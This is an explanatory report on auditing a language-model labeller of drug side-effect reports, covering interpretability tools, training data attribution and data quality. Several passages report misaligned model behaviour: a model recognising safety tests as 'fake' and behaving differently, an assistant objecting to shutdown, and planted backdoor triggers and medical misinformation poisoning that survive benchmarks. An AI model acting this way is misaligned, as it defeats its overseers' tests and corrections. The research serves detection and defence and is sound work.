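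### Features that depend on the training run

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these numbers. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward network from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were common to different runs. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Two auditors could therefore describe the same label in different terms without either making a mistake.

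The problem may be smaller than it looks from the 30% figure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. As a group, they still reflect the same structure in every run, but each run divides it up differently. An auditor could train several autoencoders and rely only on the features that recur, though this would take several times as much computation.

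The size of the dictionary of features also affects how narrow the features are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Larger transcoders tended to produce even narrower features. A labeller might likewise have separate features for admissions after a fall, admissions for surgery and admissions of children, but none for hospital admission in general.

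A convincing name for a feature is weak evidence that the feature is real. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a post by agarriga, reports that Heap and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders with automatic labelling seemed to work about as well on models with random parameters as on trained ones. This resembles the failed sanity checks for highlighted words. The post attributes the result mainly to poor automatic labelling. If so, it casts less doubt on features that people have checked by hand and tested by intervention.

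### Google DeepMind's test on a practical task

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with tricks absent from the training examples. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the numbers in one of the model's internal lists, fitted to labelled examples.

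The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was clearly worse on the new tricks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than those trained on the original numbers, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

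The autoencoder helped the team notice misleading patterns in its data, such as requests from one source ending in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) reports similar results from simpler methods on tasks of this kind, and no consistent gain from adding autoencoders to ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, though they still expect autoencoders to be useful for investigating unexplained failures. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December the team had turned from complete reverse engineering to work it could check on practical tasks.

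Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing test does not measure how well an autoencoder divides a model's activity into concepts. He argued that even a perfect division might not produce a better detector. He is right that detecting and explaining are different tasks, but the information lost in the reconstructions is a problem for explanation too, because a graph cannot include what the features do not capture.

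The result suggests trying a linear probe on the labeller first. The company could train the probe on old reports to detect hospital admissions from the model's internal numbers. If the probe detects an admission but the label is "not serious", the company could send the report to a person. The probe would show that the model contained the information. To find out whether the model used it, someone would still have to change those numbers and run the model again.

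### Reading words from the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates the numbers in a middle layer into words that the model is disposed to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The method does not need a trained dictionary of features.

The lens is a gradient method. For each layer, software calculates how a small change in a token's list would change the final-layer lists at that position and later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a table of numbers J, which converts a middle-layer list h into an approximate final-layer list:

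> word probabilities = softmax(U × rescaled(J × h))

U is the table the model uses to score the tokens in its vocabulary, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the use of that information in one prompt.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", indicating that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Suppressing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. The lens was useful in practice because an inspector who watched only the outputs would have overestimated the model's safety. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to write malicious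 code.

The company that ran these tests also built the lens and the models. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start on outside checking. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

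A deeper limitation is that the lens may miss computation that affects the label. When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens detects, a model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. Labelling a three-sentence report may well be one of the tasks that a model can do without those representations. If "admitted" and "hospital" never appeared in the lens, the auditor could not conclude that the admission had played no part.

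### What an auditor could obtain today

A company that rents its model doesn't have the parameters, so it can't use any of these methods unless the supplier cooperates. An auditor could start patching or fitting probes at once on an open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for attribution graphs that supports popular open-weights models. It works only on models for which somebody has already trained transcoders.

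Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released ready-made autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models because the cost of training them limited research outside industry. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its side-effect reports would need to check whether autoencoders trained on the original model still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activity well.

A person then has to read the graph, which takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The 71-year-old's report is that short, but the labeller's prompt is longer because it also includes the instruction and the legal definition. At three hours per graph, 10,000 reports would take one person about 17 working years, and many of the graphs would probably explain little. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes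 an attempt to automate the reading, but the evidence so far comes from short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion parameters. For now, an auditor could realistically commission graphs for a handful of disputed labels.

The attention weights, active features and error nodes all change with the prompt, so a good explanation of one label does not establish how the model will produce the next. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found broadly the same mechanism each time. But only 10 of the 27 features in the groups shared between languages appeared in the pruned graphs for all three prompts. Replacing "admitted to hospital" with "they kept me in" might also change which features matter.

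Finding nothing wrong is even weaker evidence and should reduce concern only slightly, because Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important computations in a safety audit. Finding a problem is more useful because it suggests what to test. If the graph for the 71-year-old's report shows that her age contributed more to "serious" than her admission did, the auditor can take a hundred reports of admissions, change only the patients' ages and count how many labels change.

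## Tracing an output back to training data

If the labeller keeps putting hospital admissions in the slow queue, the company will want to know where it learned to do so. Training data attribution starts from the question of how an output would differ if a given document had been absent from training. For the 71-year-old's report, the output is the probability that the labeller assigns to "serious", and the document could be an old report with a wrong label or a web page about falls.

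*Transparency by Design for Large Language Models* (Mahari and South, 2023) points out that training leaves no record of which data led to which changes in the parameters, so nobody can look up in the finished model whether a document affected a label. One could retrain the model without the document and compare the labels, but each run costs about as much as the original training. Checking every document would take one run per document, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can give different labels in a close case. A fair comparison would therefore need several runs with the document and several without.

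### A formula in place of retraining

Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation on the trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise R, the average loss over all N training examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts example z. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

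> ∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient, taken here with respect to the parameters instead of the input. If ε is tiny, the new parameters differ from θ* by a small step Δ. Since ∇R was zero at θ*, it is now approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table showing how fast each slope of R changes as each parameter changes. This gives

> HΔ ≈ −ε ∇L(z), so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying the step by the gradient of the output f turns a change in parameters into a change in the output:

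> change in f per unit of extra weight ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), gives the direction in which example z pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ adjusts for the rest of the training data. Where the average loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and z moves them little, but where it is nearly flat, z can move them far. ∇f measures how much the output depends on the parameters that moved. Removing z is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of −1/N, which reverses the sign of the effect.

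A labeller with one parameter illustrates the formula. The parameter, θ, is the probability of "serious" that the labeller gives every overnight admission. Suppose it learned from ten such reports, eight labelled "serious" (1) and two wrongly labelled "not serious" (0). If the loss is ½(θ − label)², training sets θ to the average label, 0.8. The Hessian of the loss and the gradient of f are both 1, and the gradient of the loss on a mislabelled report is 0.8, so the influence of that report is −0.8. Removing it should therefore raise the probability by 0.8 ÷ 10, from 0.8 to 0.88. Retraining on the other nine reports gives 8/9, or about 0.889. For removing both mislabelled reports, the formula predicts 0.96 and retraining gives 1.

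### Which assumptions fail in large networks

The formula works in the example because the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate both conditions. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, so the slopes that the derivation sets to zero are not zero. The loss may also be flat in some directions, in which case H has no inverse, or curve downwards, in which case θ* is not a minimum. The standard remedy, called damping, adds a small number λ to each entry on the diagonal of H. This makes the inverse exist, but the result no longer estimates what removing the example would do.

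Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accept that the formula matches retraining poorly for neural networks. They interpret it instead as estimating roughly how the finished model would change if one adjusted it to fit z slightly better while penalising large changes in its parameters and predictions. They expect this to miss large reorganisations during training. If a document helped the model form the concept of a hospital admission early on, its influence score may not reflect that.

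Even an exact measure of one document's influence can mislead when other documents contain the same information. Suppose two web pages contain the same wrong rule and together cause an error. Removing either page alone may change nothing, because the model still learns the rule from the other, so both pages get a score near zero. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small models learn grammar, warns of this kind of redundancy.

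### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10²¹ entries for a 70-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately and replaces its block of the Hessian with two much smaller tables, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For example, one of the large weight tables in the Llama model described earlier has 8,192 × 28,672 parameters. Its exact block of the Hessian would have about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, while the two smaller tables together have fewer than a billion.

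Grosse and colleagues used this method to calculate influences for models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. They found that a typical output depends modestly on many training sequences rather than heavily on a handful that the model memorised. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining data and considered only the feed-forward layers. They also studied models before any fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about fine-tuning on a set of ten thousand side-effect reports.

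The gradients also take a lot of computation and memory, since each training example's gradient has one number per parameter. *TRAK* (2023) shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a table of random numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. Its language-model experiment used mT5, fine-tuned on short abstracts. The researchers picked facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning and tested whether attribution methods could find the abstracts that stated them.

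Current software can do much more. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 processors and scored 5.6 training sequences of 512 tokens per second. At that speed, scoring ten thousand side-effect reports would take about half an hour, but scoring the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would take about 50 years on the same machine.

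To measure accuracy, they compared the estimates with the results of retraining. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 512 short passages, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The best method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects. An older method called MAGIC reached 0.833. Both methods track an example's effect through the later training steps instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum.

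This result is good, but the test conditions were favourable. Training lasted only 16 steps, and every repetition started from the same parameters with randomness switched off. The largest model in the accuracy test had 7 billion parameters, compared with 110 billion in the speed test. The figures support using such methods on a short fine-tuning run much more than on pretraining.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from the model's output. They briefly train the finished model towards that output and away from it, then measure how the loss on each training example changes. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

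### The dispute over language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they mostly do not. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score belonged to the same category as the test example. When 20 harmful examples made up half of the fine-tuning set, influence methods ranked a harmful example first for 82% to 95% of harmful outputs. When the same 20 made up 8% of the set, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 21%.

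Their test on labelling the emotion in a sentence is closest to the labeller's task. Influence methods picked a training example with the right emotion only 27% to 44% of the time. A method that compares the model's internal numbers for the last token of each text did so 88% to 92% of the time, with much less computation. But the influence methods scored at least 94% on simple arithmetic problems.

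Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. First, damping makes the inverse Hessian almost the same in every direction, so the computationally intensive methods do little more than compare gradients. Second, it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. Third, changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far. The third argument is weak because influence functions account for the direction of the move, through ∇f, as well as its length.

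The test also favours similarity over cause. A report of an overnight admission mislabelled "not serious" belongs to that category, but it could strongly affect how the model labels reports that should be "serious". Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and those chosen by internal similarity usually worked better. That shows which examples are good for training a model, not which ones caused a particular output. Still, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

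Sindlinger and colleagues designed a fairer test. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data minus every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They kept the test sentences that only the full model got right, because the removed data had probably made the difference in those cases. Then they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences came from the removed set.

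The best method scored 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the best score was 35%. BM25, a word-matching formula used in information retrieval, found the reflexive pronouns every time, though it did worse than influence functions on most of the other tests.

The low score for facts is partly due to a strict criterion, which counted a sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both the city and the country. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the highest-scoring sentences mentioned just one of them. These sentences could still have influenced the output, since a model may well predict a capital partly because the city's name is common. But some high scores looked like artefacts. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute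 to how they rescaled the scores.

Their study partly answers the critics, because influential examples were relevant on average even when they lacked the exact property. But it used GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, with one run per setting. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used 270 retrained models to validate its scores for a model with 67 million parameters, and the researchers lacked the resources to run such a check on a larger scale. An auditor can therefore use influence scores to choose which documents to investigate, but a high score does not establish that a document caused the output.

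The choice of method also changes the list she gets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Gradient-based methods agreed moderately with one another, but little with methods based on shared words.

### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues built at Ai2, finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. It uses no gradients, so it can search all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training data.

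The speed comes from an index prepared in advance. Software sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, it goes to the middle of the sorted list, determines which half the phrase must be in, and repeats. About 40 such steps are enough for a list of a trillion positions. OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. Starting from each token of the output, it finds the longest passage that also appears in the training data. It discards passages that lie inside longer ones, run across a full stop or break off in the middle of a word.
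2. It keeps the most distinctive passages. The measure is the product of the frequencies of their tokens, so long passages with rare words come first. For an output of 458 tokens it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25 by how well they match the whole prompt and output.

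In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per output. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn readers not to treat a match as a cause of the output, or even as evidence that the output is true. Suppose the labeller explains its label with the words "an overnight stay for observation is not an admission", and OLMoTrace finds them on a page about hospital billing. The model may have learned the rule from that page or from many others that word it differently. It may also have reached the label in some other way and then produced a common phrase. Removing the billing page might therefore not change the output. If the labeller outputs only "not serious", the search is useless, because those two words appear in countless documents unrelated to drug safety.

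A missing match doesn't rule out the training data as the source either, because changing a few words can prevent a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival tool on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each renamed variable interrupted the match.

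Training text can also influence an output without sharing much of its wording. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise unrelated. In the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer is about to lose its crew. These sequences had few words in common with the answer, so a search for matching text would have missed them.

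### Tracing a wrong "serious" label

Suppose the labeller wrongly marks a patient's report of a minor rash as "serious", and an auditor wants to find out why. If the cause lies in the pretraining data, there may be no single document responsible. Thousands of web pages that mention rashes alongside dangerous allergic reactions could each have made the "serious" label slightly more likely, and removing any one of them would not change the label.

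The company's own fine-tuning reports are a better place to start. Mahari and South argue that errors in pretraining data are usually harmless unless they are systematic, while errors in task-specific data matter more because there is less of it and it affects outputs more directly. They offer no measurements, but an experiment by Li and colleagues shows how strongly a few fine-tuning examples can affect a model. A Llama 2 model complied with 0.24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and about 90% after fine-tuning on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. A single web page is unlikely to have an effect that large, although how much harm false documents do in general is a separate question.

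The auditor can test whether fine-tuning caused the answer by giving the same report to the original model, before fine-tuning. If that model labels the rash "not serious" and the fine-tuned one labels it "serious", fine-tuning changed the answer. She should use the same prompt for both models and try several reports, since the original model may be bad at following the instruction.

If the results point to fine-tuning, she can use influence scores, internal similarity and a plain search for "rash" to list suspect reports, and safety staff can then check their labels. If they find 40 mild rashes marked "serious", she should test the 40 reports as a group, because each may have a tiny influence score when the other 39 teach the model the same thing. The company should repeat the fine-tuning several times with the corrected labels and several times with the original ones, using different random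 orders, and compare how often the resulting models get rashes right. If the error disappears only with the corrected labels, the 40 reports caused it, whether or not the influence scores were accurate.

### Which models allow it

Influence functions require the training data and the parameters, and the methods that follow the training steps also need a record of the training run. Text matching requires only the output and the data. Hohensinner and colleagues note that researchers can connect parts of a model to their sources only when the developer discloses both. Few developers do, so what an auditor can trace without the supplier's help depends mostly on which model the company chose:

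| Labeller built on | Company's fine-tuning reports | Supplier's pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| A fully open model, such as OLMo | Influence scores, text search, retraining | Text search of all the data, influence scores for a sample |
| An open-weights model, such as Llama | Influence scores, text search, retraining | Nothing |
| A rented model | Text search, and retraining if the supplier offers fine-tuning | Nothing |

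OLMoTrace supported three OLMo models when Liu, Blanton and colleagues published it. Its core is open-source and works for any model whose operator has the full training data. The supplier of a closed model could therefore run such searches for its customers without publishing the data, but an auditor would have to trust the supplier's claim that the index was complete.

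## How unreliable training data affects outputs

An auditor who cannot trace a wrong label to particular documents can still ask whether the training data as a whole were good enough. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance provides a fit-for-use standard for this, based on relevance and reliability. Relevant data include the key data elements and enough representative participants, and reliable data are accurate, complete and traceable. The FDA also asks sponsors to explain how they established the labels in their data.

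### Side-effect reports and web text

The company can check the relevance, accuracy, completeness and traceability of the ten thousand old side-effect reports it used for fine-tuning. For relevance, it can count how many came from patients and how many from doctors, and compare the shares with this year's reports. For accuracy, a pharmacist can recheck every label in about 330 hours, at two minutes per report. For completeness, the company can compare the set with the case numbers in its safety database, which might reveal that a whole year is missing. For traceability, it needs a case number, a date and the name of the person who chose the label for each report. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for health care, calls for this level of detail and tells developers to remove any example with harmful content.

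Nobody can check all of the pretraining text for accuracy or completeness. Developers use general web collections to teach a model language and general knowledge, and most of the text has nothing to do with drug safety. Hohensinner and colleagues give the example of FineWeb, a public collection of up to 15 trillion tokens. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without sleeping would need about 95,000 years to check it for accuracy. Nobody can judge its completeness either, because there is no list of what a general web collection ought to contain.

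Even a developer who has kept every file can't trace training text to its origins, because a web page's address doesn't establish who wrote the text or what evidence the writer had. Hohensinner and colleagues add that sources change over time and earlier versions may disappear. Developers also train more and more models on text that other models generated, and the sources behind that text are unknown too.

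Nobody can show that pretraining data are good, although they may be. Read strictly, the standard would exclude every labeller built on a large general model. But the FDA asks for descriptions of the data in proportion to the risk of the use, so it matters how much damage faulty data do.

### False statements in the training text

Models can learn false medical claims that nobody deliberately added to their training data. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, LLMs reproduce vaccine scepticism and claims for alternative cancer treatments, often with long explanations in scientific-sounding language. A reviewer may find such an answer more convincing than the claim alone.

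In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber and colleagues at New York University measured how false text in training data affects a model's outputs. They used The Pile, a public collection that many developers have trained models on. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields with misinformation. Models trained on the altered collections produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

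The researchers then reduced the amount of false text. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the result that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This could mean a relative increase or an increase of 4.8 percentage points. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary medical questions.

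The altered models did as well as the unaltered ones on five medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. This is the most important finding for a regulator, because a developer might well offer such scores as evidence that a model is safe. Inspecting a sample of the training data would also have helped little, because if one document in 100,000 is false, an inspector must read about 300,000 random documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a false one.

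Alber and colleagues had more success checking the outputs. Their software picks out medical terms in an answer and compares the stated relation between them with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations such as which drug treats which disease. It flagged 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this rate with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, says the check works with any model. The check could catch a false statement about a drug in a written summary, but it could not assess the labeller's "not serious", because that label states no relation between medical terms.

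Alber and colleagues expressed the false text as a share of the collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a larger collection would dilute a fixed amount of it. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

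Planting 250 documents in the training data worked for every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Planting 100 documents did not work. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share of the data.

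These results are more relevant to deliberate attacks than to ordinary errors on the web. Nothing in the clean text contradicted the link between the phrase and the gibberish, whereas many true statements contradict a false claim about a common vaccine. So 250 mistaken web pages would probably not change a model's answers about that vaccine. They might change its answers about an obscure drug that only a few dozen other pages mention, but the experiments did not test this.

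### Facts that appear only once

A model would still produce false statements if its developer removed every error from the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for this, concerning facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new words, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If the training text never gave the date, a guess has about one chance in 365 of being right.

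To estimate how often such gaps will matter, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a small training set contains ten statements about birthdays. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other two are about two different unknown people. The singleton rate is the share of statements about someone who appears exactly once, which here is 2 out of 10. Turing's method uses this share to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new. If many people have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up yet.

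The theorem then gives a lower limit on errors, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, W is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With a billion examples, the third term is also about half a point. If the singleton rate is 20%, meaning that 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a well-calibrated model will therefore give wrong dates at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this to at least 20% in their own illustration.

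A model is calibrated, roughly, when its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, because a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low could predict the text better by rescaling them. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but it would be poorly calibrated (a large δ), so the theorem would set no useful minimum on its error rate. The argument therefore applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, and Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in general.

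Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer and one gave partial credit. A model that guesses will sometimes be right, so it scores higher on average than one that abstains. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If the instructions require 90% confidence, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a correct one would earn one, so guessing with less confidence would lose points on average.

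Titles of obscure publications, like birthdays, may appear only rarely in the training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three gave plausible but wrong titles. The references that Elsa reportedly invented may have had a similar cause, although nobody has shown this. The labeller is less likely to make this kind of error, since most of the facts it needs are in the report. But it might have to know whether a rarely used brand name refers to a drug or a food supplement, and that fact may appear only once in the training text, or never.

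### Retracted and outdated papers

Journals retract articles when they decide that readers should no longer rely on them. The retraction notice is often on a separate page, while copies of the article stay online. A model can therefore learn the findings from many copies without connecting them to the notice. It also cannot have learned of a retraction that came after its training ended.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether journals had retracted them. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B for 88%. When a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

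False claims of retraction were rare. Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, and got 28 false claims from titles and abstracts and 55 from full texts. The models are therefore unlikely to make a reviewer discard a valid study, but their answer that an article has not been retracted is almost no evidence that it hasn't been.

An earlier test gives little support for the idea that a model could notice what is wrong with a retracted article without knowing about the retraction. Thelwall's group at the University of Sheffield and researchers in Finland had ChatGPT 4o-mini evaluate 217 retracted articles, and according to Horizons, the model failed to recognise serious mistakes in them. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* quotes Thelwall as saying that ChatGPT reported some retracted findings as true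 and classified some of the papers as high quality.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested whether retracted work gets into answers by asking three models one question about each of 93 retracted articles on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. This does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek was better at avoiding retracted work. A model that failed to recall the articles would also have a low count, and ChatGPT was the best at identifying which article a question was about.

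Outdated medical advice is harder to filter out than retracted articles, because journals do not retract a paper when a better treatment appears. According to TechSpot, even PubMed, the main database of medical literature, contains treatments and tests that doctors have since replaced. The labeller has the same problem if regulators revise the definition of "serious", because the pretraining text will contain years of material based on the old definition that was accurate when written.

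### Wrong labels and substitutes for the right label

Accurate, complete and traceable data can still train a model to predict the wrong thing. A 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm, older than today's language models, that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but had trained it to predict future medical costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

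Cost was a poor proxy, meaning a measured quantity used in place of the one that mattered. The fault lay in that use of the cost records, not in the records themselves. In the FDA's terms, the data failed on relevance. The drug company could make a similar mistake if it took its training labels from the queue to which staff had previously assigned each report. Staff may have sent some minor cases to the fast queue because a doctor had telephoned twice, so the labeller would learn to reflect doctors' persistence as well as the seriousness of the cases.

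The damage done by plain labelling mistakes depends on how they are distributed. The one-parameter labeller was trained on overnight admissions, 20% of them mislabelled, and learned to give every such report a 0.8 probability of "serious". A real labeller should do much the same if the mistakes follow no pattern. Since the software usually picks the more probable label, it will label nearly all overnight admissions correctly, more than the staff did. If the staff got 60% of them wrong, the probability will be about 0.4, and the labeller will get nearly all of them wrong.

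A small number of mistakes can also do harm if they share a feature the model can recognise. If staff made mistakes mainly when the patient sounded cheerful, the labeller could learn to treat "feels fine" as a sign of a minor event. Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues make this more plausible. A model learned to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger phrase, and adding more clean examples made little difference. But the planted examples were consistent by design. Staff who are merely careless will also label many cheerful reports correctly, which should weaken the pattern.

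### How far developers can repair the faults

Developers filter web text before training on it, which surely removes a lot of low-quality text. Hohensinner and colleagues call filtering at this scale tedious to do by hand and "treacherous to automate securely". Developers can use another language model as the filter, but its training data may be secret too. A filter for bad writing will let through retracted papers because they read like any other paper.

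Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in a model's outputs. But TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt repaired the models in Alber and colleagues' study. These findings are compatible, because trainers can write examples against well-known misconceptions but not against false claims they have never seen. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, at a rate that varied with how the planted documents had been mixed into the data.

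Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, larger ones were no better protected against planted documents than smaller ones. Many current models are far larger, so the result may not hold for them. Larger models might still be expected to cope better with scattered errors, because they train on more text, in which such errors can cancel out. This agrees with Mahari and South's view that errors in pretraining data are usually harmless unless they are systematic.

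Retrieval is the best remedy for rare and outdated facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper on the rare-fact argument, suggests having a model consult a database of facts when it answers, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data. A database can return a fact exactly after storing it once, which a model often cannot do. The company can put the current legal definition in the labeller's prompt.

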